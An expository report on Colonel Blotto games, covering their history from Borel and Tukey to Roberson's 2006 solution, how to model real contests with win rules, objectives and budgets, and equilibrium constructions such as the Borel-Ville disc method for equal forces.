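# Colonel Blotto games: dividing limited forces across contests, at once and over time

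## What the Colonel Blotto game is and where it came from

A Colonel Blotto game is a mathematical model of a contest in which two sides each divide a limited force among several places at once, and the side that sends more to a place wins it. The French mathematician Émile Borel described the first such game in 1921. Researchers have since used the model to study military planning, election campaigns, advertising and the defence of computer networks. Although the rules are simple, a general method for solving games with unequal forces and three or more equally valued places appeared only in 2006.

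### The rules

Each player has a budget, the total resources that player may commit across separate contests called battlefields. An allocation lists how much a player commits to each battlefield. Both players know both budgets and the value of every battlefield. They choose their allocations in secret and reveal them at the same time. The larger commitment to a battlefield always wins it, however small the margin (the highest-bid rule), and a player's payoff is the total value of the battlefields won. Unused resources are worth nothing, so neither player has a reason to hold any back.

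Suppose one side commits $x_c$ to battlefield $c$, the other commits $y_c$, and the battlefield is worth $v_c$. The first side collects the sum of $v_c$ over all battlefields where $x_c > y_c$, and the second side collects the rest.

Authors treat ties differently. Usually, each side gets half the battlefield's value. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead award every tie to one named player. Both conventions keep the game constant-sum, meaning the two payoffs always add up to the same total. In an experiment that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012, a tied battlefield counted as lost for both players, so the game was not constant-sum. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski (2024), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, had to rework the standard analysis to cover it. The choice of convention matters most when forces come in whole units,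 because exact ties are then common.

In this report's running example, one side has 100 units and the other has 60. They fight over five battlefields of equal value and split the value of any tied battlefield evenly.

### Why a fixed plan fails

Suppose two commanders each have 12 units to divide among three battlefields. If one sends 4 units to each, a rival who foresees this can send 5, 5 and 2, losing the third battlefield but winning the other two. The first commander could switch to 5, 5 and 2, but 0, 7 and 5 beats that, again by two battlefields to one. When forces are equal and divisible, a commander who knows the other side's split can always win by abandoning the battlefield where that side is strongest and spreading the force this saves over the other two.

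A larger budget reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the side with 100 units commits 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 to five battlefields, and the side with 60 knows this. The weaker side can win the last three battlefields by committing 21, 16 and 11, a total of 48 units. The stronger side's best fixed plan is to commit 20 units to each battlefield. The weaker side can then win two with a little over 40 units, but winning a third would take more than 60. The most a fixed plan can guarantee the stronger side is therefore three battlefields.

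The weaker side is in a much worse position, because whatever fixed plan it adopts, an opponent with 100 units who foresees the plan can outbid it on all five battlefields. The stronger side would need more than 300 units to be safe from its own plan being foreseen, since it could then send more than 60 units to every battlefield.

### Mixed strategy, equilibrium and value

A player who needs to be unpredictable can use a mixed strategy, which is a rule for choosing an allocation at random, with stated probabilities.

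A very small game shows the benefit of randomising. A defender and an attacker each have one indivisible unit to send to one of two mountain passes, and this time the defender keeps any tied pass. If both units go to the same pass, the defender keeps both passes, because one is tied at one unit each and the other at zero. If the units go to different passes, each side takes one.

If the attacker knows the defender's plan, the defender keeps one pass. If the defender chooses a plan by tossing a fair coin, the defender keeps two passes half the time and one pass the other half, an average of 1.5, whatever the attacker does. Tossing a coin also helps the attacker, who takes half a pass on average whatever the defender does, but would take nothing if the defender knew the attacker's plan.

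When both sides toss coins, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. A pair of strategies with that property is an equilibrium. The value of the game is the expected payoff each side can guarantee, here 1.5 passes for the defender and 0.5 for the attacker. These add up to the two passes at stake, so neither side can expect more than its guarantee against a competent opponent.

The same idea in symbols: let $U(s,t)$ be the first side's expected payoff when it plays the mixed strategy $s$ and the other side plays $t$. The pair $(s^*, t^*)$ is an equilibrium if

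$$U(s, t^*) \le U(s^*, t^*) \le U(s^*, t)$$

for every alternative $s$ and $t$. The left-hand inequality means that the first side cannot raise its payoff by switching, and the right-hand one means that the second side cannot push that payoff down. The middle term is the value.

The guarantee holds on average, though on any given day the defender may end up keeping only one pass. It still holds if the attacker knows that the defender tosses a fair coin, so only the result of the toss has to stay secret.

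Choosing at random does not by itself protect a player, however. If the defender's coin favours the northern pass 70 times in 100, the attacker always goes south, takes a pass seven times in ten, and cuts the defender's average to 1.3. In larger games, the weakness can be harder to see. With 12 units and three battlefields, a player might draw with equal chances from 6-4-2, 2-6-4 and 4-2-6, which beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. An opponent who always plays 7-5-0 wins two battlefields against the first, one against the second and two against the third, for an average of 5/3, compared with 3/2 in an even game. Solving a Blotto game means finding probabilities against which no such reply exists.

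In the running example, a fixed plan can guarantee the stronger side three of the five battlefields and the weaker side none, which leaves two undecided. Mixed strategies remove this gap by fixing the average number the stronger side wins under best play, which lies somewhere between three and five. Finding that number is harder, and it took researchers 85 years from Borel's note.

### Borel, von Neumann and Ville

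Borel set out the problem in a five-page note to the French Academy of Sciences. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski report that he considered both forces that can be divided freely and forces that come in whole units, including a case with 7 units on three battlefields.

Accounts disagree about how much of this Borel solved. Paarporn and Marden credit the 1921 note with equilibrium strategies for equal budgets and three equally valued battlefields. Other surveys date that solution to 1938, when Borel and the mathematician Jean Ville published a disc-based strategy in a book on probability and games of chance.

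The later date looks safer. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski credit the game theorist Sergiu Hart with a 2008 solution of the seven-unit case, which suggests that Borel raised at least some of these problems without solving them. Ville's recollections are consistent with this, though they concern the general theory rather than this game. In his *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville (May 1955)*, which appeared in English in 2009, Ville credits Borel with the principles of the theory and the definition of a strategy. That work left open the question of what a player could guarantee. Borel later asked Ville to write up the Sorbonne lectures on games of chance and pointed him to the article that had answered the question.

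That article was by John von Neumann, who proved the minimax theorem in 1928. The theorem covers any game between two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss and each side has a finite list of plans. It says that if both sides may randomise, the most one side can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold it. This amount is called the value of the game, and a Blotto game with whole units has one. The theorem does not directly cover divisible forces, which can be allocated in infinitely many ways. It also does not supply the strategies, so someone still had to work them out for the Blotto game.

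A dispute over who founded game theory began in 1953, the year *Econometrica* published the statistician Leonard Savage's English translation of Borel's note. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, recounts how the mathematician Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel was the true initiator, even though Borel had not managed to prove the minimax theorem. Von Neumann maintained that his 1928 work was independent, and Kjeldsen finds the timing consistent with this. Von Neumann had presented the result in Göttingen in December 1926 and reported learning of Borel's notes only while correcting the printer's proofs.

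### Where the colonel came from

The name "Colonel Blotto" appeared in print in June 1949, when the magazine *Fortune* published "Colonel Blotto: A Problem of Military Strategy" by John McDonald and the statistician John Tukey. McDonald was a *Fortune* writer who brought game theory to business readers. Engelsberg Ideas' profile *John McDonald* quotes him as saying, "War is chance, and minimax must be its modern philosophy." The name is usually but wrongly credited, including by Paarporn and Marden, to a memorandum that Oliver Gross and R. A. Wagner wrote in 1950 at RAND, a research organisation then working for the US Air Force.

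Tukey also published a condensed treatment in *Econometrica* that year. Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, noticed that Tukey wrote about the colonel as if readers should already know him, and looked for an earlier appearance. They found one in *The Week-End Problems Book* by Hubert Phillips, an English puzzle writer who signed work in the *New Statesman* as "Caliban" (Darling, *Phillips, Hubert*).

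In Phillips's problem 26, three hostile units occupy four mountain fortresses, and nobody knows how they are distributed. Colonel Blotto has four units and must order them to occupy one or more of the fortresses immediately. Unlike in the modern game, Blotto gets credit for enemy units overcome as well as for fortresses taken.

The date of the book is less certain than its contents. Grometstein and Shoham give 1933, while the chess historian Edward Winter gives London, 1932. Washburn (2014), in *Blotto Games*, says the colonel first appeared in "Caliban's Weekend Book of 1924", which matches neither the title nor the date in the other two accounts. The best estimate is the early 1930s. The name was very probably in print some 17 years before the RAND memorandum, and at least a year before it on the most cautious reading.

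The mathematics of the game first appeared in a note to a Paris academy, and the colonel in an English puzzle book. Tukey is the earliest author known to have combined the two. The colonel's opponent, "Captain Kije", was named later. Grometstein and Shoham trace the name to a 1959 textbook by the mathematician Samuel Karlin.

### From RAND to Roberson

Tukey's mathematical contribution was to ask which allocations a sound player could ever use. He called an allocation "good" if, in modern terms, it is part of some equilibrium strategy. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski quote his remark that some good allocations send out no units, while others send units to more than half of the sites.

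The memorandum of June 1950 went much further. Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, assumed divisible forces and a set of hills that might differ in value. Winning a hill earned Blotto its value, losing it cost the same amount, and a tie scored zero. They solved three classes of game:

- two hills, with any budgets and any values;
- three hills of any values, with equal budgets;
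- any larger number of equally valued hills, with equal budgets.

Later summaries often omit part of this list. Paarporn and Marden, for example, describe the memorandum as a solution for two battlefields, which leaves out the cases with equal budgets. Gross and Wagner also acknowledged that they had found a great many different solutions for three equal hills but could not prove that they had found them all. A RAND sequel, *The Symmetric Blotto Game*, then showed how to construct a solution in the general symmetric case, where the two sides have equal forces. The large remaining gap in the theory was the case of unequal forces on three or more battlefields.

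Military researchers needed solutions before the gap was closed. Blackett (1954) explained that a commander often has to assign forces to fronts before getting a clear picture of the enemy's deployment, and worked out how each side should distribute its forces in certain interdiction games. In *An approximate method of solving Blotto games*, Beale and Heselden (1962) were thinking particularly of opening strikes. They replaced the original game with one about the average force each side sends to each battlefield, which gave an approximate solution they could compute.

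Paarporn and Marden call the decades that followed sparse. That is fair to the general theory but slightly understates the work of defence analysts, who kept studying special cases. Washburn's references include studies of missile allocation and missile defence published between 1967 and 1987. Shubik and Weber (1981), in *Systems Defense Games*, connected Colonel Blotto with military command and control. Grometstein and Shoham, writing in the journal of the Lincoln Laboratory, analysed a variant in which an attacker may first fire missiles at a radar and then at the base it protects. The result at one site then affects the other, which the classic rules exclude. None of these studies gave a general solution for two unequal forces on several battlefields.

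The economist Brian Roberson solved the Colonel Blotto game in 2006 for any number of equally valued battlefields from three upwards. Nobody could treat the battlefields as separate problems, because a fixed budget means that committing more to one leaves less for the others. Roberson's dissertation, *The Colonel Blotto game with applications to the economic, military and political sciences*, first finds how a player should randomise on each battlefield taken alone, then joins those pieces into complete allocations. This method made it possible to solve a contest of 100 units against 60 over five battlefields.

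Much of the current literature dates from then. Hart's 2008 paper solved the whole-unit game for equal budgets and some unequal ones. It also used the General Lotto game, a relaxed version in which spending must meet the budget only on average. Paarporn and Marden describe that version as the foundation of much recent theory. They also list extensions to incomplete information, networks, more than two players and contests that unfold over time, along with applications in cybersecurity and infrastructure protection.

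The classic game is not fully solved. No formula covers every combination of budgets and battlefield values when forces are divisible, and Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski note that there is still no general description of all the equilibria when forces come in whole units. The size of the game is another obstacle. With whole units, the stronger side in the running example has 4,598,126 possible allocations and the weaker side has 635,376, so a table of every pairing would have nearly three trillion entries. Since 2016, computer scientists have published algorithms that avoid writing out such a table, including those in *Fast and Simple Solutions of Blotto Games*.

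## Describing a real contest as an allocation game

Borel's rules fit some contests much better than others. Two firms that advertise in the same five cities divide their budgets over battlefields, but the firm that spends more in a city rarely wins every customer there, and either firm can keep money it doesn't spend. Before solving such a contest, a modeller has to decide how a side wins a battlefield, what it is ultimately trying to win, whether it can save its resources, and how timing and ties work. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, classify most of these choices, and Paarporn and Marden still use parts of their scheme.

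### The win rule

A contest success function turns the two commitments on a battlefield, $x$ and $y$, into the first side's chance $p(x,y)$ of winning it. Under the highest-bid rule, with ties split evenly,

$$p(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>y\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } x=y\\ 0 & \text{if } x<y\end{cases}$$

Under the lottery rule,

$$p(x,y)=\frac{x}{x+y},$$

or one half if neither side commits anything. Each unit works like a raffle ticket. A side that sends 21 units against 20 wins for certain under the highest-bid rule, but only about 51% of the time under the lottery rule.

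The highest-bid rule suits contests in which luck plays little part. It also makes competition more intense, because one extra unit can turn a certain loss into a certain win. Under the lottery rule, an extra unit changes the odds only slightly, and a fixed plan is often good enough.

Many real contests lie between the two. A common compromise, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, raises both commitments to a power $r$, so that $p = x^r/(x^r+y^r)$. With 20 units against 12, the larger side wins 62.5% of the time when $r=1$ (the lottery rule), about 74% when $r=2$, and over 99% when $r=10$. Another variant gives one side a head start. An incumbent party that begins 5 units ahead in a district can hold it with 10 units against 14. Paarporn and Marden use this version to model loyal customers and existing defences.

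### What counts as success

In the classic game, each side tries to maximize the total value of the battlefields it wins. In other contests, a side needs only to reach a threshold, and winning battlefields beyond it earns nothing.

| Objective | A side succeeds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | each win adds its own value | sales in separate markets |
| Majority | it wins more than half | control of a legislature |
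| Every battlefield (weakest link) | it loses none | defending a pipeline |
| Any battlefield (best shot) | it wins at least one | cutting that pipeline |

The two sides can have different objectives. A pipeline's defender has to hold every section, while the attacker only has to break one. Paarporn and Marden also describe networks that combine these aims. To keep a message route open, the defender must hold every node on at least one path. To block all routes, the attacker must break at least one node on each path.

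The sides may also disagree about what each battlefield is worth. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) allows for this. Suppose one side values a harbour at 3 and a hill at 1, while the other values the harbour at 1 and the hill at 3. If each side wins the place it values more, their payoffs add up to 6. If each wins the place it values less, they add up to 2. The game is therefore not constant-sum, and one side can gain without the other losing.

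### Budgets, timing and ties

In the classic game, unused resources have no value. This fits an army that must fight tomorrow, which gains nothing by leaving a regiment in barracks. A company can put unspent advertising money to other uses, so a model of the company should count every unit spent as a cost. In both cases the loser gets nothing back, unlike in an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays.

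The choice of game also depends on how strict the budget is. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* points out that a Blotto player who randomises must stay within budget on every possible draw. If a firm can overspend in one campaign and make up for it in the next, the General Lotto game is a better description, because it requires players to meet the budget only on average.

A game with simultaneous moves assumes that neither side learns the other's allocation before choosing its own, even if they act on different days. If one side can watch the other deploy, or if the battles come one after another and each side can react to earlier results, the game needs stages.

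When forces are divisible, the tie rule seldom matters. One exception is a contest of 300 units against 60 over five battlefields, where the stronger side can match its rival's entire force everywhere by placing 60 units on each. If the stronger side wins ties, it is certain to take all five battlefields. If ties are split, the rival can send all 60 units to one battlefield and take half of it. The rule matters more when forces come in whole units, though Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski found that the known ways of constructing equilibria still work under a range of tie rules. With more than two players, the usual convention gives everyone tied for first place an equal chance of winning. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (2026) also allows unequal chances, provided that a tied player's chance never rises when others join the tie.

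### When several contests are really one

Facing rivals in several places does not by itself create a Blotto problem. Kovenock and Roberson make this precise with a short result. Suppose each side wants the largest total value, cares only about averages, and pays a separate cost for its commitment to each battlefield. Its expected payoff is then

$$\sum_j \big[\,v_j\,p(x_j,y_j)-c_j(x_j)\,\big],$$

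where $v_j$ is the value of battlefield $j$ and $c_j(x_j)$ is the cost of committing $x_j$ units there. No commitment appears in more than one term, so a side does best overall by doing best on each battlefield separately. The supposed war is a set of independent contests.

Two evenly matched firms compete in two cities, each worth 100, under the lottery rule. Advertising costs 1 per unit, and both firms can buy as much as they like. In equilibrium each spends 25 in each city, because at that level one more unit would add about 1 to its expected winnings, which is what the unit costs. If the first city's value rises to 300, both firms raise their spending there to 75. They still spend 25 in the second city, and each can plan its campaign there without considering the first.

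If each firm instead has exactly 20 units, with no way to buy more and no other use for them, it commits 10 to each city when both are worth 100. When the first city's value rises to 300, the split becomes 15 and 5. Each firm halves its commitment to the second city, even though nothing there has changed, because using a unit there means giving up what it could have earned in the first city, and that amount has risen from 2.5 to 5.

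A spending limit has this effect only if it binds. Suppose each firm has 60 units and can keep what it doesn't spend. While both cities are worth 100, each firm wants to spend only 50 in total, so the cities remain separate contests. After the rise, each firm wants to spend 100 but has only 60, which it splits 45 and 15.

A player's objective can link battlefields even when nobody has a budget. A party that needs three seats out of five gains nothing from a fourth, so the value of winning one seat depends on the results in the others.

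Shared equipment also links battlefields. Suppose there are five battlefields worth 40 each, each unit of force costs 1, and the larger force wins each battlefield. Only one side can pay 50 for a command system that adds 20 units to its force on every battlefield, and that side also wins ties. In Kovenock and Roberson's equilibrium for this kind of game, that side buys the system with probability 3/4 and makes an average profit of 50, while its rival's average profit is zero.

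### The example of 100 units against 60

In the running example, each side divides a fixed budget among five battlefields of equal value. Under the classic rules, the stronger side wins an average of 3.5 battlefields in Roberson's solution. Changing one rule at a time gives quite different results.

| Rules | Result for the side with 100 units |
|---|---|
| Classic rules | 3.5 battlefields on average |
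| Lottery rule instead of highest bid | 3.125 battlefields on average |
| The rival sees its allocation first | 3 battlefields |
| It sees the rival's allocation first | 5 battlefields |
| It must hold all five; the rival needs one | succeeds 1 time in 6 |
| It needs one; the rival must hold all five | succeeds 94% of the time |

The last two rows use Paarporn and Marden's formula, which assumes that budgets need only hold on average and that the defender wins ties. Defending five places against an attacker who needs only one has the same effect on the defender's chances as multiplying the attacker's budget by five, so the defender's 100 units in effect face 300. With each side's forces held fixed, changing the objective therefore matters far more here than changing the win rule.

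A majority objective would change the answer again, but no known formula gives the new answer. Paarporn and Marden report that researchers have solved majority contests analytically only for three battlefields.

### Battlefields that affect one another

Under the classic rules, winning a battlefield is worth the same whatever happens on the others. Russell Golman and Scott Page relaxed this assumption in 2009 with a family of games they called General Blotto games. In one version, which Kovenock and Roberson describe, the players compete over each battlefield and each pair of battlefields. A player's strength on a pair is the product of the forces it commits to the two battlefields, and the stronger player wins the pair. Five battlefields therefore produce fifteen contests, five over single battlefields and ten over pairs.

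Multiplying the forces in each pair of battlefields penalises a side that leaves some empty. The stronger side's earlier plan of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 loses three of the five battlefields to a reply of 0, 0, 21, 16 and 11. When pairs are also counted, the weaker side wins the three pairs formed from those battlefields but loses the seven that include a battlefield it abandoned. Its share of the contests falls from 60% (three of five) to 40% (six of fifteen).

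This version still has no equilibrium in fixed plans, but one does exist if the players compete over every possible group of battlefields, from single ones up to the whole set. With equal budgets, an even split is such a plan because it gives the largest product over all the battlefields that the budget allows. An opponent who won both a group and the group of all the remaining battlefields would have a larger overall product, which is impossible. The opponent can therefore win at most one group from each such pair and can never win the whole set, so an even split always secures at least half of the contests. A player who uses it does not need to randomise, even against someone who knows the plan.

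### Battlefields that are themselves games

Commanders still have decisions to make after their troops arrive. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) models this as a contest with two levels. The players first divide their soldiers among the battlefields in secret, then play a further game on each battlefield, with payoffs that depend on how many soldiers each side has there.

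In one test case, the lottery rule decides each battlefield, and the loser's loss equals the winner's gain. Before the result, either side may double the stakes, and if both do, the stakes quadruple. A side with 8 soldiers against 2 wins 80% of the time and expects to gain 0.6 of the original stake, or 1.2 if it doubles. But it doesn't know that it faces only 2, so, as in poker, it has to weigh its own strength against a guess about the other side's.

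The second level matters because of that secrecy. If both sides could see the numbers before playing, a modeller could replace each battlefield's game with its value, and the result would be an ordinary Blotto game with an unusual win rule.

Afiouni and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists when soldiers can't be divided and payoffs add up across battlefields. An equilibrium may not exist when the overall payoff is the average result on the worst battlefield. For example, an attacker might be able to take one of two forts. Always attacking the same fort reduces the worst average to zero, but a defender who expects this can reinforce that fort. Attacking each fort half the time is harder to counter, but each fort then survives half the time, so the worst average rises to one half. With this worst-battlefield payoff, an equilibrium does exist if only the defender allocates soldiers.

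This aim also differs from holding every battlefield. In the example with random attacks, the worst average is one half, but one of the forts falls every time.

### Common modelling errors

Treating money that could be kept as a fixed budget can badly overstate how much the rivals will spend. Take 100 units against 60 again, with the highest-bid rule, but let every committed unit cost 1. Kovenock and Roberson give the solution, which comes from Roberson's work with Dmitriy Kvasov:

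- If each battlefield is worth 10, both sides commit only 25 units on average. They win 2.5 battlefields each, and neither makes a profit, so the stronger side's extra money is no help to it.
- If each battlefield is worth 40, the weaker side commits all 60 units and the stronger side about 77 on average. The stronger side wins about 3.1 battlefields.
- Only when each battlefield is worth about 67 or more does the stronger side spend all 100 units and win the classic 3.5.

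Another error is to confuse a share with a chance. If both sides spread their forces evenly, the stronger side has 20 units against 12 in each of five districts, and the lottery formula gives 62.5%. If that is its share of the vote in each district, it wins all five, but if it is its chance of winning each district, it wins 3.125 on average and takes a majority about 72% of the time. The distinction doesn't affect the average total value when the parties add up vote shares or expected wins, but it matters a great deal when they need a majority.

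Even the 72% depends on luck being independent across districts, as it is in Kovenock and Roberson's model. If a single national swing decided all five districts together, the chance of a majority would fall to 62.5%, though the average number of districts won would stay the same.

Finally, a win rule chosen because it is easy to compute may describe a different contest from the real one. The method in *Finding Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Continuous Games through Deep Learning* (2019) fails on the highest-bid rule because the payoff jumps suddenly, so the paper uses the smooth payoff $\tanh(x-y)$, which runs from −1 to 1. This payoff depends on the unit of measurement. A lead of 10 soldiers is worth almost 1 when forces are counted in single soldiers, but only about 0.1 when they are counted in hundreds. Changing the unit makes no difference under the highest-bid or lottery rule.

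The paper's tests used budgets between 0 and 1, where the curve is nearly straight unless one side puts most of its budget on a single battlefield. If the curve were perfectly straight, moving units between battlefields would change nothing, because the leads would always add up to the difference between the budgets. A smooth rule can therefore remove much of the problem the modeller set out to study.

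## Finding the best play when both sides have equal forces

When both sides have the same budget, each can use any strategy the other can, so neither can guarantee itself more than half the total value. This gives the value of the game without any calculation. The harder task is to find a way of randomising that no reply can beat.

### Six soldiers on three battlefields

Suppose each side has six soldiers to divide over three equally valued battlefields. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. One optimal strategy is to send 0, 2 and 4 soldiers to the three battlefields, with all six orders equally likely.

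An opponent who sends $x$ soldiers to a battlefield then meets 0, 2 or 4 there, each with probability one third. The opponent's average score on that battlefield is:

| Soldiers sent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

Up to five soldiers, the score is exactly $(x-2)/3$. A sixth adds nothing, because five already beat anything the shuffle can send. The score is therefore never more than $(x-2)/3$, and the total for any six soldiers is at most

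$$\frac{x_1-2}{3}+\frac{x_2-2}{3}+\frac{x_3-2}{3}=\frac{6-6}{3}=0.$$

Three replies show the bound at work:

- 2, 2, 2 wins one battlefield, ties one and loses one, whatever the order, so it scores zero every time.
- 1, 2, 3 scores +1 against two of the six orders, −1 against two and zero against the other two, which averages zero.
- 6, 0, 0 averages 1 − 2/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, because it wastes a soldier on a battlefield it had already won.

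A reply that breaks even against an optimal strategy may still be a bad strategy. For example, an opponent who plays 3, 3, 0 beats 2, 2, 2 by two battlefields to one, and averages +1/3 against 1, 2, 3 placed in random order.

The same idea repairs the earlier strategy of rotating 6, 4 and 2 across three battlefields, which loses on average to 7, 5, 0. The average commitment is now 4 units per battlefield, so the player should make 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 equally likely on each one. This requires a mixture of allocations, since a single allocation has only three numbers to shuffle. The player chooses 0-4-8 with probability 2/5, and 0-6-6, 2-2-8 and 2-4-6 with probability 1/5 each, then shuffles the chosen numbers across the battlefields. Every allocation uses exactly 12 units, and 7, 5, 0 now scores an average of 3/5 + 1/5 − 4/5 = 0 against the mixture.

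Hart (2008) found the general solution for equal forces divided into whole units in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*. The solution uses a simplification that Dziubiński (2025) explains in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*. If one side assigns its numbers to the contests in random order, the order of the other side's numbers doesn't matter, so the game reduces to choosing a list of numbers.

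### Why each commitment should be uniform

The six-soldier solution fails if the opponent can split a soldier. An opponent who sends 2.01, 2.01 and 1.98 against 0, 2 and 4 in random order averages +1/3, because 2.01 beats 2, whereas 2 would only tie. When forces are divisible, a player has to avoid favouring any particular amount.

Suppose two sides each have 12 divisible units to split across three equal battlefields, and one side's commitment to each battlefield is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. An opponent who sends $x$ units to a battlefield wins it with probability $x/8$, or for certain if $x$ is 8 or more. The opponent's 12 units therefore win at most 12/8 = 1.5 battlefields on average, or half of them. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) gives the general form of this proof. With budget $B$ and $n$ equal battlefields,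 each commitment should be uniform between 0 and $2B/n$, twice the average commitment.

The budget determines the upper limit. A uniform draw averages half its maximum, so a maximum of 8 gives an average of 4 per battlefield, or 12 across all three.

With a flat distribution, the opponent can't gain by moving units between battlefields, because each unit up to the limit adds the same one-eighth chance of a win wherever it goes. If a player instead always sent between 3 and 5 units to each battlefield, the opponent could send 5, 5 and 2 and be sure of winning two.

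Gross and Wagner believed that every solution for three equal hills had these uniform marginal distributions but could not prove it. Roberson proved it in a 2006 paper, as Bichler and Ghosh note.

### Why separate draws break the budget

A player can't apply this result by drawing three numbers between 0 and 8 independently. Their total averages 12, but half the time it exceeds the player's force of 12.

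Scaling each set of draws to total 12 satisfies the budget but makes the strategy easier to beat. A scaled commitment falls below 6 with probability 5/6, compared with 3/4 for a uniform one, so an opponent who plays 6, 6, 0 wins 5/3 battlefields on average instead of 3/2. Discarding the draws that overspend is no better, because the remaining ones leave units unused.

The three commitments must total exactly 12 every time, because a total that never exceeds 12 can't average 12 if it ever falls short. The player therefore needs a coupling, a way of drawing the three commitments together so that each is uniformly distributed and their sum is fixed. *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings* (Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic, 2022) connects this with joint mixability, the question in probability theory of when random quantities with given distributions can always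 add up to the same total.

### The disc construction

Borel and Ville's solution of 1938 answers that question for three equal battlefields with a piece of geometry. Gross and Wagner describe it using a hemisphere. For a budget of 12 units, the steps are:

1. Draw an equilateral triangle 12 units high, and let each side stand for one battlefield.
2. Draw the circle that just touches all three sides. Its radius is 4.
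3. Place a hemisphere of the same radius over the circle, and pick a point on its curved surface, with equal areas equally likely.
4. Drop that point straight down onto the disc.
5. Measure the distance from the landing point to each side, and commit that many units to the corresponding battlefield.

The three distances always add up to 12. To see why, join the landing point to the triangle's corners, which cuts the triangle into three smaller ones. Each has a side of the original triangle as its base and one of the distances as its height. If the side has length $s$, comparing areas gives

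$$\tfrac12 s\,(h_1+h_2+h_3)=\tfrac12 s\times 12,$$

so $h_1+h_2+h_3=12$.

Each distance is also uniformly distributed, because of a property of the sphere that Archimedes discovered. If two parallel planes a fixed distance apart cut through a sphere, the band of surface between them has the same area wherever they cut. A band near the edge of the sphere has a smaller circumference, but its surface slopes more, and the two effects cancel exactly. Vertical cuts parallel to one side of the triangle divide the hemisphere into eight slices, each one unit thick. Each slice contains one eighth of the surface, so the landing point is equally likely to lie in any of them. The same argument applies to the other two sides.

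A computer needs only two random numbers for this. Let $z$ be the height of the chosen point as a fraction of the radius, uniform between 0 and 1, and let $\varphi$ be a random compass direction. The commitments are

$$x_k=4\left[1+\sqrt{1-z^2}\,\cos(\varphi+120^\circ k)\right],\qquad k=0,1,2.$$

If $z=0.6$ and $\varphi=0$, the side sends 7.2, 2.4 and 2.4 units.

Using the hemisphere puts more points near the rim than choosing evenly over the flat disc does. Allocations are more lopsided towards the rim, where they can be as uneven as 8, 2, 2 or 6, 6, 0. Choosing evenly over the disc puts too many points near the middle, so an opponent who plays 6, 6, 0 wins about 1.61 battlefields on average.

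### More than three battlefields

Gross and Wagner extended the construction to any larger number of equal battlefields by replacing the triangle with a regular polygon that has one side for each battlefield. Such a polygon also has a circle that touches every side, and the same arguments about areas and slices apply.

If both sides in the running example had 100 units, each would use a regular pentagon around a circle of radius 20. Each commitment would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 40 units. The draw used above, $z=0.6$ and $\varphi=0$, would give commitments of about 36, 24.9, 7.1, 7.1 and 24.9 units.

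Battlefields on neighbouring sides of the pentagon tend to receive similar amounts. The opponent may know this pattern, and even which battlefield belongs to which side, but can't benefit from it without seeing the amount sent to one battlefield in time to infer the next.

### Battlefields of unequal value

For three hills of different values, Gross and Wagner make each side of the triangle as long as its hill's value. They again drop a random point from a hemisphere onto the inscribed disc, but now join the point to the corners and divide the force in proportion to the areas of the three smaller triangles this makes, instead of the point's distances from the sides.

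Suppose the hills are worth 3, 4 and 5 points, and each side has 12 units. The triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has an inscribed circle of radius 1, and the forces sent to the hills are uniformly distributed from 0 to 6, 0 to 8 and 0 to 10. On average, each hill receives force in proportion to its value. An extra unit from the opponent adds a one-sixth chance of winning 3 points on the first hill, a one-eighth chance of winning 4 on the second, or a one-tenth chance of winning 5 on the third. Each is worth half a point, so an opponent with 12 units can't expect more than 6 of the 12 points.

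The hills' values can be the side lengths of a triangle only if no hill is worth as much as the other two together. Otherwise both players send everything to the most valuable hill. If the hills are worth 7, 3 and 2, for instance, a player who holds anything back for the smaller hills loses 7 points and wins at most 5.

With more than three battlefields, grouping reduces the problem to one already solved. Bichler and Ghosh treat several battlefields as one, draw a commitment for the group, then split it among the members in proportion to their values. For example, with battlefields worth 1, 1, 1 and 2 and 10 units a side, combining the first two gives three groups worth 2, 1 and 2, which could be the sides of a triangle. The first group's commitment is uniform from 0 to 8, so halving it gives each member a commitment uniform from 0 to 4, as required.

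This works whenever no battlefield is worth more than half the total value. A player adds battlefields to a group until the next one would bring the group's value above half, then starts a new group, and never needs more than three. If one group is worth exactly half, the player merges the others and divides the budget between the two halves with a single uniform draw. If one battlefield is worth more than half, both sides again send everything there.

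Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti (2020), in *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game*, credit Gross's 1950 RAND sequel, *The Symmetric Blotto Game*, with solving the equal-budget game for any number of battlefields of unequal value. In 2018, Caroline Thomas added a direct geometric method that keeps every battlefield separate. It uses an irregular polygon whose side lengths match the battlefield values, provided one circle can touch all the sides.

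The order of the sides can determine whether such a polygon exists. For four battlefields, the two pairs of opposite sides must have the same total. Values of 1, 2, 4 and 3 work in that order, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, but they fail in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Values of 1, 1, 1 and 2 fail in every order, although grouping still solves the game.

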